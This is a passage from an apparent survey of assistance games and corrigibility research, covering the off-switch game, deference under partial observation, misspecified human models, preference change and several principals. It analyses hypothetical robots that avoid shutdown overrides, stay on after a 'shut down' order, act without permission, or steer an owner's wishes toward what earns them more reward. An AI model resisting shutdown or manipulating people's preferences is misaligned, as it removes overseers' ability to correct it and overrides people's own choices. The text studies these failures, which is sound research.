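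In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Its program has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54. A robot with the error always takes the risky action, so the person loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown order that the robot weighs like any other evidence doesn't change this.

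The result changes if the order to shut down overrides the robot's choice. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it chooses the risky one. Her payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.9. The emergency stop on a robot arm is such an override, because it removes power from the motors. It works equally well on a robot with a fixed reward.

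Carey shows that a faulty robot may have a reason to avoid situations where it predicts an override will apply. Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward will make it shut down even when nothing is wrong. They could instead try to make it indifferent to shutdown by giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. In Carey's version, a tiny gain or loss elsewhere then determines whether the robot keeps its off switch available.

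Carey also criticises a check that Milli and colleagues proposed. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, and if its model predicted those orders badly, it keeps obeying permanently. The check fails if the robot confuses two actions. A robot that uses the same label for putting papers in a drawer and putting them in the bin could predict every "put away" order correctly during the trial and then throw the papers out.

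These examples show that a robot's incentive to accept correction depends on the same code whose errors correction is supposed to guard against. They don't favour fixed rewards, because a fixed-reward robot with a missing minus sign would file the papers too. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot that has no reason to interfere with it even if much of its other code is wrong. He thinks an assistance game could probably accommodate this design.

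### Many rounds, and the burden of answering

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, and her answer costs her nothing. Freedman and Gleave change both assumptions.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. In the first, the robot proposes filing the papers and the owner tells it to shut down. A one-round game would end there. But 99 rounds remain, and the robot may have learned only that she doesn't want the papers filed. If it might still be useful to her in another way, it has a reason to stay on and propose something else.

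Part of the problem is that she has only two answers, so "shut down" has to cover both "not that" and "nothing at all". Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. If she still says "shut down", the robot can infer that nothing it could do would be better for her than being off, so it has no reason to stay on. This fix assumes that she chooses correctly between "wait" and "shut down", which is harder for someone in a hurry.

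Long plans cause another difficulty, because a person will find it harder to judge a plan with forty steps than to judge whether the robot should pick up a particular mug. If she makes more mistakes about long plans, the robot has more reason to discount her answers. It could ask about each small step instead, but Freedman and Gleave note that a robot that asks before touching every cushion is practically useless.

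The burden of answering can also stop the robot from asking at all. Suppose the office robot is 95% confident, the owner errs 5% of the time, and answering lowers her reward by 0.5. Waiting is worth

$$9.5 - 10.5 \times 0.05 - 0.5 = 8.475$$

This is just below the 8.5 for filing at once, so the robot files without asking. But suppose she says "stop" before it starts. She has already made the effort of speaking, and her remark lowers the robot's confidence to 50%. Filing is then worth −5, so the robot stops.

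A robot can act without asking permission and still obey when someone objects. The off-switch game treats acting without asking as refusing oversight, but for a collaborative robot the two are very different, as long as the person is watching and the robot moves slowly enough for her to object. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree. In their examples, robots that failed to shut down typically paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out a plan that a person had just rejected.

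### When the robot knows something she doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a software assistant helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code for the job was written for 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code), but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following to her.

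| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it gains 2. These choices are worth 1 on average across the two versions.

They can do better if she keeps the same rule as before but the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. The four outcomes are 3 and −1 for legacy code, and 0 and 5 for modern code, for an average of 7/4. This is the best they can do without talking to each other, and it requires the assistant to act without her permission half the time. She makes no mistakes given what she knows, but the assistant, unlike her, knows that legacy code can do little harm.

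If the assistant tells her which code it has and always waits, she can allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, at least one best plan has the assistant always defer to her.

Sharing only part of the information can make the assistant wait for the human's decision less often. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. She decides less often because her extra knowledge lets them divide the work better. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

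None of this hurts her by the model's measure, because she gets more reward each time. It matters if that reward leaves out something she cares about, and Garber and colleagues note that such rewards may not capture everything people want. They also leave open how often games like these arise in practice. One plausible case is a robot arm that can feel a mug slipping before its owner sees it, and few people would want the arm to ask before tightening its grip.

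In all these models, the robot defers only when it estimates that doing so will serve the person best. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a goal in its own right. The design has five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact on the world, and doing the task. Weights rank them strictly, so success at the task can't compensate for failing to defer. Nayebi claims to prove that this works both in the game Garber and colleagues defined and over many steps.

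This is close to LeCun's suggestion of putting safeguard terms into a fixed objective. Its advantage is that the robot doesn't become less willing to stop as it learns about her preferences. Its disadvantage is that unconditional deference loses value. In the file-deletion game, it lowers the value from 7/4 to 1 unless the assistant also tells her which code it has. Someone must also define deference correctly, though that is a much smaller job than writing down everything she wants.

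## When the robot misreads people

A robot relies on its model of people when it asks questions, accepts corrections or defers. Premise 4 is that what people say and do is usable evidence of what they want, but the robot can use that evidence only if its model is roughly right. A designer has to supply this model, just as she would have to supply a reward. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn that designers could end up replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the problem of specifying a human, which may be just as hard. The robot can be wrong about how people make mistakes, what they might want, what they could have chosen, and whether they are trying to teach it.

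### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose the owner prefers ground coffee but makes instant every morning, because ground takes five minutes and she is too sleepy to think that far ahead. The robot considers two possibilities, that she prefers instant or that she prefers ground. In either case, the coffee she prefers is worth 2 points more to her, even after accounting for the wait. With β at 1, the noisily rational model gives her an 88% chance of making instant if she prefers it and a 12% chance if she prefers ground. After three mornings, the robot's belief that she prefers instant has risen from 50% to 99.8%. But she would have made instant whichever she preferred, so its belief should have stayed at 50%.

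*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person with the same fault, who sees only the rewards a few steps ahead. She heads for a poor reward nearby because the better one is out of sight. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. Across the simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the irrationality did. When the robot knew what kind of mistake the person was making, some kinds even helped it infer her reward.

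A robot can't learn both what its owner wants and how she errs from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. If the owner usually puts her mugs away but sometimes leaves one at the edge of the counter, the robot can't tell from this behaviour alone whether she wanted that mug there or left it by mistake.

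| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Mugs kept safe | Mostly well, with lapses |
| Mugs broken | Mostly badly, with lapses |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the reward |

All four accounts predict her behaviour equally well, in this kitchen or any other. The noisily rational formula has the same ambiguity. It depends on β times the reward, so a person with reward r and a β of 1 makes the same choices as a person with reward −r and a β of −1. Designers rule out the second reading only by assuming β is positive.

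Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The last two accounts in the table are about as short as possible, because they only restate her behaviour. The second is about as short as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. A realistic account is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, an irrelevant number that people have just seen shifts their bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. They argue only informally that a realistic account is longer, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language.

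The robot therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these, or they couldn't agree as often as they do about each other's motives. I don't think this defeats premise 4, because in a kitchen the robot can learn a lot from mild assumptions. For example, it could have both coffees ready when the owner comes downstairs. If we assume that she drinks the one she prefers when neither takes any effort, the robot learns more from that one morning than from a year of watching her reach for the jar.

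### How accurate the model has to be

No designer will get the assumptions exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a robot that picks the single reward that makes a person's actions most likely. The paper measures the error in the robot's human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives the person's actions the right probabilities and grows as its probabilities move further from the right ones.

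Their first result shows that for any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations, there can be a person who fits the model as closely as we like and still misleads the robot badly. The squared error in the robot's estimate of her reward is more than half the largest possible. In a household version of their example, someone who likes dim light sets a dimmer between 0 and 1. She mostly chooses low settings, but she also has an intense liking for a tiny range of settings around 1. Because the range is so small, her behaviour as a whole barely departs from the model. But if the robot sees her choose 1, it concludes that she likes bright light.

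This requires her quirk to fall exactly on the setting the robot happens to see. Hong and colleagues then find a condition that rules out such cases. Write θ* for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the robot's estimate, π* for her real behaviour and π̃ for the robot's model of it. The condition is that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against those parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

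$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

With plenty of data, the robot chooses θ̃ to minimise its loss, which is the average negative log-probability that its model gives to her actions. Because the loss curve bends upward, the loss at θ* exceeds this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ* and θ̃. A perfect model of her behaviour would have a loss lower than the loss at θ* by exactly the KL divergence. No θ can do better than that, so the loss at θ* exceeds the minimum by at most the KL divergence. Combining these two bounds gives the formula.

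Log-concavity means, for example, that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can break this condition. In that task, going up from the centre of a small grid is best if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. In her 2023 talk, Dragan said the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

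Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that expected near-perfect flying inferred the wrong location. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of models that more and more closely matched that program. The robot's error shrank as its model improved, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, although the robot had only one number to learn. The researchers also measured the error in that number, not the harm from acting on it, and they note that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss.

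### What the robot never considered

A person may want something that none of the robot's candidate rewards captures. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot's candidate rewards account for distance from the table but not from people. Her push happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower.

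More pushes can make this worse. Suppose the robot considers only "low" and "high". It expects someone who wants the arm low to push it down 80% of the time and up 20%, and someone who wants it high to do the reverse. The woman doesn't care about height, but because of how the arm bends, 60% of her sideways pushes lower it and 40% raise it. Each downward push multiplies the odds on "low" by 4, and each upward push divides them by 4. The second column below shows the robot's belief if it starts at 50%.

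| Pushes down and up | "Low", out of two candidates | "Low", out of three | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 94% | 29% | 69% |
| 12 and 8 | 99.6% | 16% | 84% |
| 18 and 12 | 99.98% | 7% | 93% |

The robot becomes almost certain of something false, although it applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Its confidence reflects only how much better "low" predicts the pushes than "high" does, even though neither predicts them well.

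The last two columns add a third candidate, "neither", under which she pushes up and down equally often, and give each of the three a starting probability of one third. With this addition, the robot gradually recognises that it doesn't understand her. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) generalise this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot holds a joint belief over the reward and β, rather than treating β as fixed. If her input looks close to random under every reward the robot can represent, its estimate of β falls and it learns little from her.

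That calculation is too slow while someone is pushing an arm, so the 2018 paper uses a shortcut based on effort. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount as her actual push u. With k joints, its estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Suppose the arm has seven joints and her squared effort is 30. If the gentlest push would have taken 29, β̂ is 3.5, so she was probably correcting the height. If it would have taken only 2, β̂ is 0.125. Most of her effort went into something else, so the robot hardly changes its weights.

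Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup, then calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. When that feature was missing, β̂ was usually close to zero, but the push still changed other features noticeably, so a robot without the check would have learned something the person didn't intend. In a further study with people and a real arm, the check reduced this unintended learning.

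The check doesn't tell the robot what the woman wants, and it can miss the problem. If 70% of her pushes had lowered the arm instead of 60%, the robot with three candidates would be 75% sure of "low" after 20 pushes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake a missing reward for slight noise, and that this happens more often as it considers more rewards, because one of them is more likely to fit by accident. They think the robot would need much more, and more varied, input to find out that no single reward fits all of it.

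### Options she never had

The robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices, although a cheaper, larger bag is nearby. A robot that thinks she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew that she had seen only one bag, it would learn nothing from her choice, because she would buy that bag under any reward.

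Freedman and colleagues then simulated a person who shows a robot the best path she can across a grid with patches of lava. They varied which paths she could choose from and which ones the robot thought she could. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by being wrong about her options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Paths on the robot's list | Could she choose the best path? | Average loss |
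|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

In every row the median loss was zero, so the robot usually chose an equally good path anyway. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses. In one example, the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options left out the worse path but included several shorter ones with less lava, so she seemed to have picked the worst path available. The robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. This mistake is as bad as the one caused by the missing minus sign in Carey's example, but it happened without a programming error.

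Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the last row less likely. This doesn't solve everything, since the peanut robot's list was already longer than the shopper's. They drew most of the lists at random, but they also tested a more natural mistake, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal and the robot thinks she could have stopped elsewhere. The loss in that test was 0.666.

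### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

In an assistance game, the robot benefits from expecting the person to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argued that this expectation also gives her more control, but it backfires if she isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan use the example of a robot that is learning whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement.

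| What the robot assumes | Its belief that grass is allowed |
|---|---|
| She is just walking | 33% |
| She is teaching | 0% |

Suppose a person is just walking and is allowed on the grass. She takes the pavement half the time, and when she does, a robot that expects her to be teaching it wrongly becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. It then has no reason to ask her. If she is teaching and the robot doesn't realise, it is only less certain than it could be.

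Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game with a shared reward. Write H₀ for a person who simply does the task and R₀ for the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the reward they share, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first step holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀, the second because teaching R₀ does at least as well as not teaching it, and the third because R₁ is the best response to H₁. So a robot that expects a lesson from someone who isn't teaching never does better than a robot that fails to notice a lesson.

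A test of this used recordings of 60 people steering through a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or penalised. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with the first group than the plain robot did with the second. But the plain robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, a difference that wasn't significant.

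Part of the explanation is that people differ in how they teach. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulation, this variation lowered accuracy to 90% for the robot that expected teaching, which would still have beaten the plain robot. Real people must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

They also gave the robot a model that predicted people's moves much better, but the robot inferred their rewards no better. They show that a model that predicts better can even infer worse. Suppose three people take the same ambiguous action, two of them wanting B and one wanting A, and the robot initially gives A and B equal probability. If its model correctly treats the action as equally common among people who want A and people who want B, the robot stays at 50% for each person, and the three right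 answers get a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. If its model wrongly treats the action as twice as common among people who want B, they get 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 14.8%. The wrong model does better because the robot's prior understates how many people want B, and the model's mistake happens to compensate.

One idea is to use language models as the robot's model of people. Dragan said that she had made little progress on modelling people over the years and hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour would help, but she presented no results. A language model may well predict what people do better than the noisily rational formula, but a good test would have to check whether a robot using it recovers what they want. *CLARA* found that recent vision-language models overestimate how well they have understood vague commands, which is also some reason for caution.

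A robot can also stay uncertain about how a person teaches. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) describes a robot that holds a joint belief over what the person wants and how she teaches. In the paper's example, a person points to one screw that counts as short, and the robot sorts the rest. If she points to a 3-centimetre screw, she may mean that it is the longest short one, or she may have picked any short screw. If she later points to a 5-centimetre screw as short too, the robot can tell that the first wasn't meant to mark the boundary.

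This robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one style for everyone. It also recovered over time from a wrong starting belief about how common each style was. When the starting belief was wrong, a robot that allowed for both styles but never updated its belief did worse than one that assumed the more common style. In a second simulation, Losey and O'Malley tested users whose styles varied along a continuous scale, and again the robot that learned the style chose better actions. It performed well even when they added noise that its model didn't include. However, all the users were simulated, and each kept the same style throughout.

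### Compared with a wrong reward

A robot that learns from corrections can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose an arm travels at the right height but 10 centimetres too close to its owner, who loses one point per trip for each centimetre of error. If the arm's reward is fixed, it springs back whenever she pushes it, so she loses 10 points a trip. If it can learn how far to stay from her body, a few pushes reduce the loss to zero. If it can learn only about height, it still passes 10 centimetres too close, and her pushes might also teach it to travel 12 centimetres too low, so she loses 22 points a trip.

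Let p be the probability that the arm can represent what she is correcting. Learning loses 22(1 − p) on average, so it beats the fixed reward, which loses 10, only if p is above about 55%. If the arm could reliably recognise and ignore pushes it doesn't understand, the loss when it can't represent her correction would be 10 instead of 22, and learning would be at least as good as the fixed reward for any p. This is a strong argument for confidence checks, even imperfect ones.

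The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people can find and fix them. A mistake in a fixed reward is present at delivery, so engineers have some chance of catching it in tests. The learning arm's mistake appears only after an owner has pushed the arm, and another owner's arm may go wrong differently. Designers may also use one human model for many tasks, so a mistake in the model, or a repair to it, can affect all of them.

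When the robot is uncertain about its objective, the designer no longer has to decide how much each thing matters to every owner, but still has to anticipate what might matter and how people will show it. If the reward is fixed, pushes from the person standing next to the arm do no lasting good, but they can do lasting harm if the robot learns from them using a bad model of human behaviour. She will probably push the arm again when it starts travelling too low.

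## Whether there is one thing that people want

When the owner pushes the arm back up, the robot still assumes that she wants it at a particular height and that it has only misjudged which one. Premise 5 is the same assumption applied to everything else, that people want something stable enough to learn and serve. If they don't, a better model of people won't help.

The mathematics so far requires her preferences to be *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes she either prefers one or finds them equally good. It also requires that her preferences stay the same while the robot works, and that a single number can capture how good each outcome is for her. The usual justification for the single number is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if someone's preferences are complete, are never circular, and meet two further conditions about gambles, she chooses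 as if maximising the average of some utility function.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether she has one at all. An assistance game can represent only the first kind of uncertainty, because the robot spreads all its probability over candidate rewards and leaves none for the possibility that no reward fits.

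### Choices she cannot rank

Suppose a woman with limited use of her hands has a robot arm that can either feed her or steady her hand while she feeds herself. Being fed takes ten minutes instead of forty, which leaves her more time with her visitors, but she is proud of feeding herself. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good.

If she is torn between having the robot feed her in ten minutes and feeding herself, we can check whether she values the two options equally by offering to feed her in nine minutes instead. If she did, this small improvement would lead her to choose the robot. If she is still torn, no single number per option can describe her preferences, because the nine-minute and ten-minute meals would both need the same number as feeding herself, yet she prefers nine minutes to ten. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,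 2024) calls this a *preferential gap*. It cites experiments in which people have such gaps and traces many of them to *incommensurable* values, which share no common scale.

Some decision theorists think a gap like this is a mistake because it leaves her open to a bad series of trades. She agrees to swap the nine-minute meal for feeding herself, since she prefers neither, and then swaps that for the ten-minute meal for the same reason. She ends up worse off than she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Thornley and Petersen, which says she should refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then reject the ten-minute meal, and she could keep her gap without losing anything.

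The robot may still misread her if it insists on an answer at every meal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person with two utilities, which here could be ease and independence. When someone forces her to choose, she weighs the two against each other, but the weight she gives to ease varies a little around its average t. Write Δ₁ for how much better being fed is for ease, and Δ₂ for how much better it is for independence. The chance that she chooses to be fed is then about

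$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,\lvert \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 \rvert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much her weighting varies. Take t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If being fed is 4 points better for ease and 3 points worse for independence, its average advantage is 0.5, and she chooses it 76% of the time. If it were 0.6 better for ease and 0.4 better for independence, the average advantage would also be 0.5, but she would choose it practically every time.

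A robot that assumes she has a single utility therefore wrongly concludes that she is reliable about easy choices but makes careless mistakes about the hard one. If it is also certain of that utility, it will make the hard choice for her instead of deferring to her.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person answer that she can't rank the options, and having the robot learn several utilities. In one simulated example, their program recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices in which the person could accept more than one option. The robot then counts an action as better only if it is better on every utility. They prove that, for a person who makes no mistakes, no other action is better than deferring in this sense. The same may be true of feeding her without asking, so the guarantee doesn't rule that out. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot also still needs to be uncertain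 about what she wants.

The third answer is important because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues, behavioural data alone cannot show whether someone's values are incommensurable. If the arm only records which meal she chooses, it can't distinguish a hard choice from a whim.

Spizzirri objects that keeping several utilities only postpones the problem. When the robot acts, it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and Spizzirri thinks asking about every decision doesn't scale. This objection is serious for a system that makes thousands of decisions unattended, but much weaker for a robot arm that serves one woman at her own table, because it can ask her before lunch.

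Many household jobs don't raise the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. Similarly, someone who wants her coffee carried can trade a few seconds against a small chance of a spill.

A fixed stated reward does no better on the hard choices. The designer has to assign a numerical value to the woman's independence, and the arm then feeds her at every meal or at none. A sensible designer might instead have the arm offer both options at each meal, which requires no inference about her.

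### Wants that change, and robots that change them

Even if she can rank the two meals today, she may rank them differently next month, and the arm may have caused the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan (2024), let the person's reward function change from one step to the next, and the robot's actions can affect what it changes to.

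Their main example is Bob, who would hate a system that showed him conspiracy theories, but would want more of them once it had made him a believer. The feeding arm can create the same situation. Suppose the woman wants to feed herself. If the arm feeds her, she rates that day at −10, but she gets used to it and rates each later day of being fed at +10. She gives a rating of 0 to any day on which the arm holds back, and after such a day she goes back to wanting to feed herself.

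If the arm adds up her ratings as she gives them, feeding her for n days earns −10 + 10(n − 1), which is −10 for one day, 0 for two, and 280 for thirty. An arm that plans a month ahead will therefore feed her from the first day, against her wishes. It doesn't have to deceive her, and by the second week she is sincerely satisfied. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple settings in which the change is permanent. If the changed person's average reward is even slightly higher, a robot that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her.

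Learning more about her doesn't solve this, because their analysis already assumes that the robot knows every reward function she might have and how each one arises. The original assistance game avoids the question by assuming that her reward never changes. A robot built on that assumption would take her contentment in the second week as evidence that she had wanted to be fed all along.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of success. In the feeding example, with a month to plan for, they work out as follows.

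| What the arm tries to maximise | What it does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at the time | Feeds her | Gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her rating of the whole month at its end | Feeds her | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Ratings by what she wanted at the start | Holds back | Can lock in her first wishes |
| Ratings by what she would have wanted without the arm | Holds back | Gives up on improving her wishes |
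| Ratings at the time, without altering her wishes | Holds back | May leave little the arm can do |
| Today's rating only | Holds back | Cannot plan ahead |
| Ratings by one reward the designer selects | Depends on the reward | Someone must decide which is right |
| A result no worse than inaction by any reward she might have | Holds back | May allow nothing but inaction |

Several of these approaches succeed here only because of how the example begins. Suppose she came home from a hospital where nurses had fed her for months. An arm that follows her initial wishes would keep feeding her, and if she began to want to feed herself, it would try to make her want to be fed again. Considering only today fails when influencing people brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which people enjoy at first and later resent.

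The last definition is the most cautious. The robot discards every plan that is worse than doing nothing by at least one of her possible reward functions. From the rest, it chooses a plan that no alternative beats by one reward function without being worse by another. The arm could still bring her a glass of water, since she would welcome that whichever way she wanted to eat, but it could not feed her.

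Suppose the same numbers describe physiotherapy. The arm makes her practise holding a spoon, which she hates on the first day and values from then on. In this case, holding back looks like a failure to help, although the mathematics hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. We therefore can't tell from her reward functions which changes are acceptable, and someone has to judge that separately.

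A partial answer is to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this can handle changes in preference that come from learning, but not changes in what someone values. They propose that robots follow the standards of a good assistant, which include not manipulating people. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such standards can be incommensurable too. Helpfulness and respect for her independence are incommensurable, but a therapist could still give the arm a workable rule, such as never taking over a task she is trying to relearn unless she asks.

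Letting her choose the task doesn't remove the incentive either. A household robot that earned 10 points for tidying and 4 for cooking, and maximised its total over the week, would gain by steering her towards asking for tidying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the *robot* incomplete preferences. It would compare outcomes only when her sequence of requests was the same, and would have no preference between sequences. They admit nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

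How much these problems affect a fixed reward depends on what the designer measures. If the reward includes points from a satisfaction button, the arm has the same incentive to change what she presses. If the reward counts only food that reaches her mouth without spilling, the arm gains nothing by changing her wishes unless they interfere with feeding her. But that reward becomes outdated when her wishes change for her own reasons, and the arm won't detect the change.

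### One robot, several people

Ana and Ben work on opposite sides of a panel that a robot holds. Ana wants it at 100 centimetres and Ben wants it at 80. Even if the robot is certain of both preferences, they don't determine where it should put the panel.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to this case. Each person h has a private reward R<sub>h</sub>, and the designer adds a *social welfare function* W, which combines everyone's rewards into the quantity the robot maximises:

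$$R = W(R_1, \ldots, R_N)$$

W might be the sum of the rewards, or the smallest of them. If one position is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and another is worth 5 to each, the first has the larger sum and the second has the larger minimum. Neither person's behaviour shows which rule is fair.

According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, the robot must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if it and all the people satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and share the same beliefs, and if it respects any preference the people all hold. The theorem does not specify the weights. It also assumes complete preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that gaps in one person's preferences make comparisons between people even harder.

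Ana and Ben also have a reason to mislead the robot. A sole owner shares her robot's reward, so she gains nothing by teaching it something false. But Ana and Ben each want their own reward, while the robot pursues the total. Suppose each loses the square of the distance between the panel and the height they prefer. The total is then highest at the average of the two preferred heights, so the robot watches each of them set the panel alone and takes the average. If both are honest, Ana shows 100, Ben shows 80, and the robot chooses 90. If Ben shows 60 instead, the robot chooses 80, the height he wants. In general, his best choice is to show twice the height he wants minus the height Ana showed.

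Fickinger and colleagues use the same formula to search for misleading demonstrations. Two simulated people each showed a robot one path across a small grid, and the robot inferred a single reward from both paths. The second person cared about two of the grid's three features. She did best by taking her honest path if the first person cared only about one of those two features, but did better with a misleading path if the first person cared only about the third.

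No inference rule removes this problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard to the case where the demonstrations matter little compared with the robot's later work. In that case, to give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, a robot that does not randomise must either let one person decide or limit itself to two possible outcomes.

Lying has a price, however, if Ben has to work at the height he shows. Let α be the share of the weight that he gives to his own working time, with the rest going to the robot's later work. If Ana is honest, his best demonstration falls short of his real preference by

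$$\frac{20\,(1-\alpha)}{1+3\alpha} \text{ centimetres}$$

| α | Height Ben shows | Height the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 79.5 | 89.7 |

If he can show heights only in steps of 10 centimetres, he can't exaggerate slightly, and honesty is his best strategy once α exceeds about 43%. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper with the same main title, proves a more general result for robots that maximise the sum of people's rewards. If people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work, that work reveals their preferences honestly. The result doesn't require a dictator or a limit of two outcomes. A robot that works beside people all day may well meet the condition, but one that learns from the staff for an afternoon and then runs alone for a year probably won't.

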